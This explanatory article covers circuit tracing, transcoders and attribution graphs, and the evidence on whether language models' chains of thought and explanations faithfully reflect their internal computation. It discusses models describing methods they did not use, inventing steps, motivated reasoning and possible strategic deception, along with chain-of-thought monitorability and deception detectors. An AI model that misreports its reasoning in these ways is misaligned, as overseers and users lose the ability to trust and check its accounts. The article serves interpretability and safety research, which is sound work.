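# Circuit-tracing evidence on whether language models' stated reasoning matches their internal computation

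## What it would mean for a model's words to match its computation

Circuit tracing is a method for following the internal steps a large language model takes from a prompt to an answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are very large networks of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on text rather than from a programmer's instructions. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The paper reports a broad set of case studies applying the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

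A model's stated reasoning is any explanation it gives in words of how or why it reached an output, whether it writes out steps as it works or explains the output afterwards. Circuit tracing lets researchers compare this reasoning with evidence other than the model's own words. The comparison matters because people already rely on those words. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using step-by-step reasoning also treat the written steps as a way of interpreting the model. The share was 16 of 42 among medical papers and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems. Whether this reliance is justified depends on what it would mean for the words to match the computation, which depends on how a model produces text.

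### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces one more, appends it, and runs again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as a recursion:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here S₀ is the user's prompt, Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". (Strictly, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and a sampling rule picks one. Levy and colleagues treat the random draw as part of M.)

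A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token. The network first turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, in which attention alternates with an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so a later token's vector can take in information from an earlier one. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a score for every possible next token. For scale, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open Chinese model, V4-Pro, with 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. It has 1.6 trillion adjustable settings, of which 49 billion are used to produce any one token.

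Between the prompt and the new token there are only vectors and operations on them, not sentences. When Lindsey and colleagues write that a model reasons "in its head", they mean within the forward pass. A vector may hold some quantities that correspond to concepts with English names, such as "Texas", and others that don't, and many of these quantities are active at the same time.

A model's output words also could not hold all of its computation. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that one token carries about 15 bits, while a vector of 2,560 numbers can hold about 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. A model need not use all of that capacity, so the ratio probably exaggerates how much is lost, but some information is. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a final vector that represents several plausible next steps, or real uncertainty about which is right, while the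 token records only the option selected.

Levy and colleagues use an analogy to explain what carries over from one pass to the next. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you may read the board and add one word. You would soon learn to write down interim results, but the board would not show the thinking you did between words.

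For the analogy to be accurate, the person in the room should relive every earlier ten-second interval before writing again. At each pass, the network recomputes the vectors at all earlier positions or fetches them from a cache, and attention lets the newest position read them. A result the network computed three words ago but never wrote down can therefore still influence the next word. Levy and colleagues are still right that the tokens alone determine everything, because the same tokens always produce the same vectors.

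### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its final answer. Users first got models to write these steps by asking for them ("let's think step by step"). Developers now also train "reasoning models" to write them at length, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

The written steps can be part of the computation that produces the answer. Within a pass, information moves only upward through the layers, which limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence. Writing a token feeds a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. They distinguish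 this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. On an easy problem, a model may write out steps it does not need, and those steps need not be the ones that produced the answer.

A model can need a step to reach its answer even if the step doesn't describe what the model did. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all those before it. To get 42, one pairs the earlier numbers from opposite ends of the list, multiplies each pair and adds the products: 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. A program that prints the sequence and reads it back to calculate the next number needs every number it has printed. But the printout doesn't show the multiplications, and a reader could not work out the rule from it with certainty.

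Levy and colleagues also point out that the same program could add 10 to every number it prints and subtract 10 when reading it back. The printout would then run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. A model may likewise use the words in a chain of thought differently than we do. This is possible, but it is a weaker general reason for doubt than the point about missing steps. Models learn from a great deal of human writing, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. Levy and colleagues also mention such a bias as a reasonable hypothesis. A written "14" therefore probably does mean 14, but it doesn't show how the model got that number.

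When someone asks a model how it reached an answer it has already given, the model generates its explanation in new forward passes over text that includes the answer. The explanation therefore can't have caused the answer, but it can still be correct. The model might draw on vectors from the earlier computation, which attention can still reach. Or it might give the textbook method for that kind of problem, in which case the explanation is correct only if the model happened to use that method.

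Ordinary training gives little reason to expect a model's words to match its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that a model learns to explain mathematics by simulating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do mathematics "in its head" with no such guide. Training a model to predict text does not check its explanations against how it does the mathematics.

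### What "faithful" means

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. The paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other, and the dangerous case is a plausible explanation that is unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program actually reached its prediction.

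Nobody can therefore establish that a model's explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who already understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find somewhere it diverges from what it explains. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of problem.

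Barez and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires a faithful chain of thought to be sound, meaning that it follows correct standards of reasoning, as well as causally relevant and complete. Soundness seems out of place here. If a model makes an error in its internal computation and its written steps report that error exactly, the chain is unfaithful by their definition, even though it is what an engineer looking for the error would want. The narrower definition separates whether a model reasons well from whether its words describe how it reasons.

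### Four ways for the words to fail

An account may leave out a cause, as when a manager tells a rejected applicant that the winner had more experience but doesn't mention that the winner is the manager's nephew. Omissions are hard to judge because every account has them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that describing a computation spread across a whole network in prose requires compression and selection, so a missing cause shows that the account is incomplete, but not necessarily that it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues ask for completeness but do not insist that the words map one-to-one onto the computation. A sensible standard is to call an omission unfaithful when the missing cause decided the outcome, so that a reader who trusted the account would wrongly predict what happens next time. The manager's omission meets this standard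 because the applicant would wrongly expect the more experienced candidate to win next time.

A model's account may describe a different method from the one it used. For example, a cook who salts by taste might tell a guest "one teaspoon per litre" because that is the amount in the cookbook. The soup may be excellent and the recipe sound, so checking either would not reveal the mismatch. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the text. In what Barez and colleagues call silent error correction, a written step contains a mistake and a later step continues from the correct value without mentioning the error. Some computation that the model did not write down must have produced that value.

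A model's account of its reasoning may include a step that never happened. Lindsey and colleagues borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting" for a model that makes up an answer without regard for the truth, and such an answer can include invented steps. Some of these claims are easy to disprove, such as when a model with no internet connection says it looked something up online. Claims about internal steps are harder to disprove, because a tool that captures only part of the computation may have missed the step.

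Finally, the steps may be there to reach an answer that was already fixed. This is motivated reasoning. For example, a club treasurer who knows that the committee wants the trip to cost £500 adjusts the estimates until they add up to £500. Each estimate may be defensible, and the total does follow from them, but a reader would wrongly assume that the treasurer got the total from the estimates, when he chose the estimates to fit it.

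Defining faithfulness by how information flows can miss motivated reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and as unfaithful when it bypasses the chain. This captures idle steps very well. But if the prompt suggests an answer and the model builds its steps to reach it, the suggestion may influence the answer through the chain, as the definition requires. The answer then depends on the written steps, even though they misrepresent how the model chose them.

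### Why a mismatch is not yet a lie

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual philosophical definitions of lying and deception. To lie is to make a false statement that one does not believe. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone else to believe something false. Honest mistakes, jokes and fiction are neither. A model that misdescribes its own reasoning is therefore lying only if it has some internal representation of how it reached the answer and tends to state something else anyway.

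A network can carry out a procedure without internally representing that it did so. People can also use a method without knowing it. For example, cyclists steer briefly to the right before turning left, but most sincerely deny doing this.

Whether models have the kind of beliefs that lying requires is controversial. Williams and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that information inside a system counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour in a fitting way, which can be true to varying degrees. Defining deception as any persistently misleading output would avoid this difficulty, but it would also remove the reason for looking inside the model, since its internal state would no longer matter.

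In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Only the last is the strategic deception that worries people about AI, but from the outside the dog can look much like the poker player. One can tell them apart by changing what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical is probably acting from habit. Similarly, one can test whether a model's false account of itself varies with what the reader could check. Smith and colleagues also note that a prompt can change what a model treats as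 true, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may be sincere in its own context.

By these standards, describing a different method from the one used is the least like a lie, because the model lacking information about its own computation could explain it. Motivated reasoning is closer to a lie, because the model must at least represent the answer it is working towards, though it need not represent its stated reasoning as a pretence. In either case, the judge who trusts the unfaithful explanation is mistaken.

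### What prompts and outputs cannot settle

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and checking whether the answer and the stated reasoning change with it. If one added sentence reverses the answer and the stated reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause.

Behavioural evidence cannot show which steps led a model from a sentence to its answer. Suppose two pupils multiply 25 by 12. One adds ten 25s and two 25s, while the other multiplies 12 by 100 and divides by four. Both get 300, and their answers would still match if the teacher replaced the 12 with other numbers. If both then say they used the first method, only the first pupil's account is faithful, even though both gave the same answers to the same questions. Slips and response times might reveal the second pupil's method, and Williams and colleagues defend behavioural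 evidence of that kind as a way of narrowing down the possible mechanisms. But it can only distinguish between mechanisms that produce different behaviour.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, say that these tests measure self-consistency. A model's answers and explanations might stay consistent with each other however the prompt is changed, yet still come from separate computations that in principle need not share parameters.

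Researchers can also edit the chain of thought. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains that this works because a model restarted on altered reasoning cannot distinguish it from its own. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) bases a definition on a test in which researchers change a middle step so that it no longer follows from the previous one, then check whether the next step follows the altered text or the original problem. This is a better test than checking whether the chain is coherent, because a rationalisation can be coherent too. It can show that the model depends on the written step, but not how a forward pass turned that step into the next one. Learning that requires examining the vectors in between, which is the purpose of attribution graphs, diagrams of which internal components influenced which others.

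## How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing produces a diagram of which components inside a model influenced which others. The model's own neurons are hard to interpret as components, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a stand-in for the model from more interpretable parts, trace the steps in it, and then check those steps in the original model. The paper is the technical companion to the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

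### Why single neurons are hard to read

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector that reaches it. If the sum is high enough, the neuron becomes active and adds a fixed set of numbers to the vector, scaled by how active it is. Attention also adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running total of what the layers have added. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

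Researchers can't follow a model's reasoning just by listing its active neurons, because neurons are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Each neuron then responds to three concepts, so its activity alone doesn't show which of the three is present. This arrangement works only while few concepts are present at once, because two concepts together can activate all four neurons, making it unclear which two are present.

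A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. In the four-neuron example, each pair is a feature. Nobody knows in advance which combinations of neurons matter in a real model, so researchers train another network to find them.

### Replacing neurons with features

One such network is a transcoder, which is trained to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input vector. It has far more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at once. These units are the features. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace connections between features. They also examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool, without knowing which came from which.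 They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

Transcoders make tracing easier, which this comparison doesn't measure. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network. To learn how one of its features affects another on the far side of an MLP, researchers still have to work through all the neurons in between. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the connection between two features becomes a simple multiplication.

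Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later layer. This shortens the diagrams, because models often repeat a concept across layers to keep it strong. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1.

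In symbols, the features in layer k have activations

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k. The encoder matrix Eₖ has one row for each feature. Multiplying Eₖ by xₖ gives each feature a number, which is higher the better xₖ matches that feature's row. JumpReLU leaves the number unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The result, aₖ, is a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero.

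The transcoder then reconstructs the output of the MLP in layer k from the features in that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₖ = D₁ₖ a₁ + D₂ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖₖ aₖ

The decoder matrix Dⱼₖ holds the vectors that features in layer j write to layer k. If yₖ is the MLP's real output, training adjusts the encoder and decoder matrices to minimise

Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The sum over k measures how far the reconstruction is from the real output in each layer. The sum over i covers every feature and penalises the active ones. Here dᵢ is all of feature i's output vectors concatenated, and the researchers choose c and λ. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, making it more active barely increases the penalty. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features. Including ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from reducing the penalty by making the activations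 tiny and the output vectors huge.

The setting λ controls the balance between the two sums. If it is too low, so many features are active that they are no easier to read than neurons, and if it is too high, the features leave out much of what the MLP does. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features, 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5%.

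Researchers label a transcoder's features by reading the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. Features in early layers often respond to particular words. Many in late layers make a particular word more likely and get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. Some features remain polysemantic. For example, one that they included in a "Michael Jordan" group activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

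All this takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours to train on an H100, an AI chip. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, calculate that the size of a cross-layer transcoder grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, because every feature needs a separate output vector for each layer it can write to. But researchers have to train a transcoder only once for each model, and can then use it on any number of prompts.

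### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's output gives a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but only a fairly rough approximation of it. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was moderately hard because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. But small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

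To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is valid only for that prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add this difference back as a constant. In the diagram, it appears as an error node. Error nodes influence later nodes but have no inputs, and nobody can interpret them.

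They also freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention pattern sets how much each position takes from each earlier position. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size before a layer uses it. The pattern and the denominators normally depend on the vectors in complicated ways. With both frozen, attention still carries information between positions, but it multiplies that information by fixed numbers. The diagram can then show what moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier word, which is a serious gap for some prompts.

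The local replacement model reproduces all the original's activations and its output exactly, because its error nodes make up whatever the features miss. This would be true even of a transcoder with random features, though the error nodes would be enormous, so the exact match is not evidence for the method. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, a simple curve that matches a complicated one at a chosen point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Researchers can tell whether the features work as the original model does only by changing something.

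The freezing makes the input to each feature a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. The feature is active if the sum exceeds its threshold.

### What an arrow in the graph means

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. An edge, drawn as an arrow, gives the contribution of one node to another. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

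A(s→t) = aₛ Σₖ dₛₖᵀ Jₖ eₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛₖ is the vector it writes to layer k, and eₜ is the target's row in the encoder matrix. The matrix Jₖ describes how a vector written at layer k travels to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. If both features are at the same position and attention isn't involved, Jₖ leaves the vector essentially unchanged. The edge is then the source's activation times the overlap between what the source writes and what the target reads. A positive edge pushes the target towards being active, and a negative one pushes against it.

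Edges leave out effects that pass through other features. To include those, researchers have to follow the paths. The numbers in this example are invented. A model reads "People in Lyon speak" and predicts "French", and its graph has five edges:

| From | To | Contribution | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" (token) | "France" (feature) | 6 | 0.75 |
| Error node | "France" (feature) | 2 | 0.25 |
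| "Lyon" (token) | "French" (output) | 2 | 0.20 |
| "France" (feature) | "French" (output) | 5 | 0.50 |
| "speak" (token) | "French" (output) | 3 | 0.30 |

The "France" feature has an activation of 8, with 6 from "Lyon" and 2 from the error node. The output has a score of 10, with 2 from "Lyon", 5 from "France" and 3 from "speak". "Lyon" therefore directly supplies 0.2 of the output's input. It also supplies 0.75 of the input to "France", which supplies 0.5 of the output's input, so the indirect influence of "Lyon" is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Its total influence is 0.575, most of it indirect. The total influence is 0.3 for "speak" and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the error node.

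Removing "Lyon" confirms its influence of 0.575. The output loses 2 directly. "France" falls from 8 to 2, so its contribution falls from 5 to 1.25 and the output loses another 3.75. The total loss is 5.75 out of 10. But if "France" had a threshold of 3, it would switch off completely and the output would lose 7. Influence is therefore only an estimate of the effect of removing a node. It seems to be a useful estimate, because Ameisen and colleagues found that, on a sample of 20 prompts, it predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

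For a whole graph, they put the shares into a matrix N, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying N by itself gives the influence along paths of two edges, multiplying again gives paths of three, and so on. The total is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because no path in the graph loops back on itself. When they calculate the shares, Ameisen and colleagues ignore minus signs, so a node that inhibits the answer counts as much as one that promotes it. A high influence shows that a node matters, not which way it pushes.

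The same calculation shows how much of a graph the features explain. In the invented example, the tokens account for 0.575 + 0.3 = 0.875 of the influence on the output, and the error node accounts for the other 0.125. Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' share the replacement score. On a real prompt that ended in "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

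### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for about 80% of the total influence. They then do the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, with a threshold of about 98%. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, and the choice greatly affects what a reader sees. In the graph for one made-up acronym, the default node threshold left 55 nodes, while raising it to 95% left 236.

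The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, and all three fed into the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one unit. They tried to automate this step, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

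The boxes in published diagrams are therefore partly the researchers' interpretation. The arithmetic gives the edges between individual features, but people decide which features to group and what to call each group. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the features, so they could not adjust the diagram to suit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

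Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a simple example. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training. The output doesn't show which happened, because it is the same either way and the model wrote down no intermediate step.

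In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". So the model combines the state with the instruction to name a capital. But "Dallas" features also promote "say Austin" directly, without going through "Texas". Both explanations were partly right, because the model worked out the answer in two steps and also had a direct association between the two cities.

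To test the graph, the researchers inhibited each group of features in the original model by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. General damage to the model would not explain why it lost the right state but still named a state capital.

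To replace the intermediate step, the researchers first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with other places, though they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

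If the model gave the textbook explanation for its answer, that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would be largely faithful. It would describe a step the model took, though it would leave out the shortcut. Changing the state was enough to change the answer, so a reader who trusted the explanation would make roughly the right prediction about the model.

### What an intervention proves

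An intervention tests the graph's predictions by weakening, strengthening or swapping features in the original model. However, some results would match those predictions even if the graph were inaccurate.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and what it writes to layer 2 may already help produce the activity in layer 3. Adding a change to the feature separately at every layer could therefore count the change twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature changed. They then hold the outputs at those values and let the model run normally from there, with the attention patterns still frozen.

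Within the chosen range, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph, because the same fixed multiplications produce both. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. If researchers inhibit A, B falls automatically, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. The test is whether C and the word also change, because those effects pass through parts of the original model that the researchers have not fixed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

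By this standard, the weakening of "Texas" when the researchers inhibited "Dallas" may prove little, depending on which layers were involved. The answer "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, because the original model had to combine the features that the researchers had labelled "California" with the request for a capital and produce the right city. That would be a remarkable coincidence if those features had nothing to do with California or if the model did not use the state to find the capital.

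Interventions can also show how paths are arranged. When the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph showed one path from "Michael Jordan" and another from "sport". Inhibiting either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but affected the other path less. This is consistent with parallel paths that depend little on each other.

But a successful intervention doesn't show that the graph is complete, or that a path has as much effect in normal operation as in the experiment. Researchers often have to push features well beyond their usual values. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" group, which contains a single feature, barely changed the output, but multiplying it by −5 did have an effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such large changes are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism, and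 the rest keeps working. That is plausible, but it means the Sacramento result shows only that overriding the "Texas" step can change the answer, not how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the shortcut.

### Tracing open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they can use the method on open models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library and a website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can enter a prompt and explore its attribution graph. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *circuit-tracer*. It finds and displays graphs and runs interventions, and they tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, now lists transcoders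 for versions of Google's Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

Tracing is fast once a transcoder exists. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that producing a graph takes seconds for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. They limit each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Many of the available transcoders, including those for Qwen-3, cover one layer each, because cross-layer transcoders are harder to train. Training cross-layer transcoders is becoming easier, however. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training one for Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 chips.

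Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have used these tools and their own versions to repeat some of the original work. In a joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe tracing the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" through Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features, and also a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. So neither the two-step path nor the shortcut is unique to Claude or to the transcoder Anthropic trained for it.

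## How circuit tracing can go wrong

If a model's explanation includes identifying the state before naming its capital, but the attribution graph does not include that step, then either the explanation is unfaithful or the graph is inaccurate. Trusting the graph over the explanation makes sense only if the tool would have shown the step had the model taken it, and often it would not have.

### A quarter of prompts

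Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that even this is hard to quantify. The estimate measures how often the graphs were useful, not how often they were accurate. A tidy graph can satisfy its readers and still be wrong, while a graph made up mostly of error nodes is useless but doesn't mislead anyone.

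The published cases all come from the quarter of prompts on which circuit tracing gave useful results. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They are enough to establish that a commercial model sometimes describes a calculation it did not perform, but not how often this happens, because mismatches may be more or less common on prompts where the method doesn't work.

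Circuit tracing is also hard to apply to long texts. Anthropic reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours per graph and one graph per token, tracing a 2,000-token chain of thought would take one person about three years of full-time work.

Researchers can also misread the features. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features for addition from example passages, they thought one stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could check labels for addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. Nobody can list every prompt that might involve refusal or honesty, so a wrong label for a feature related to either could easily go unnoticed. Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues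 wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

### How closely the stand-in matches the model

The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so testing it requires changing something and checking whether both models respond in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues first tested pairs of features. They removed the earlier feature from the original model, measured how much the later one changed, and compared this change with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly and 0 that its ranking was no better than chance. Strong influences in a graph are therefore usually real, but there are many exceptions.

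They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that they point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, however well the sizes match, so nearly all the error at this stage seems to come from the effects' direction rather than their size.

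The discrepancies compound over further layers. The error in direction grows gradually, while the size can become badly wrong, and larger transcoders do worse on both. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales a vector that has grown and the local replacement model does not. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of them.

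The interventions in the case studies are a coarser test because they usually change a whole group of features and check whether other groups become more or less active. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try the change at several layers and use the layer where it has the greatest effect. An effect they find this way is real, but it may be larger than a typical one.

On some prompts, the features capture almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably learned little about such text. This limitation matters because people trying to bypass a model's safeguards often write this way.

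Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so the suppressed features don't appear in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without a suitable comparison, a researcher wouldn't know which of the millions of inactive features to look for.

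### Why the model looked there

Freezing the attention pattern can remove the whole explanation from a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than to others, such as "visiting" or "sad".

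They found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list. If the model explained that it chose B because the war ended in 1945, this graph would neither support nor contradict that explanation. Similarly, a graph can show that a hint in the prompt influenced the answer but not why the model used the hint.

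Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which scores how strongly the current position should attend to each earlier one. For a current position q and an earlier position k, a head's score is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the vectors at the two positions, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If features make up both vectors, so that x_q = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ and x_k = Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, the score becomes

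score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

plus some terms for a bias and for whatever the features miss. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. The largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention to that word.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributed to each arrow in the graph. Doing this with transcoders is impractical because an enormous number of sequences of heads can connect two features that are many layers apart. They therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. But the step through an MLP is then no longer a simple multiplication, so an arrow may be hard to interpret or hold only for that prompt.

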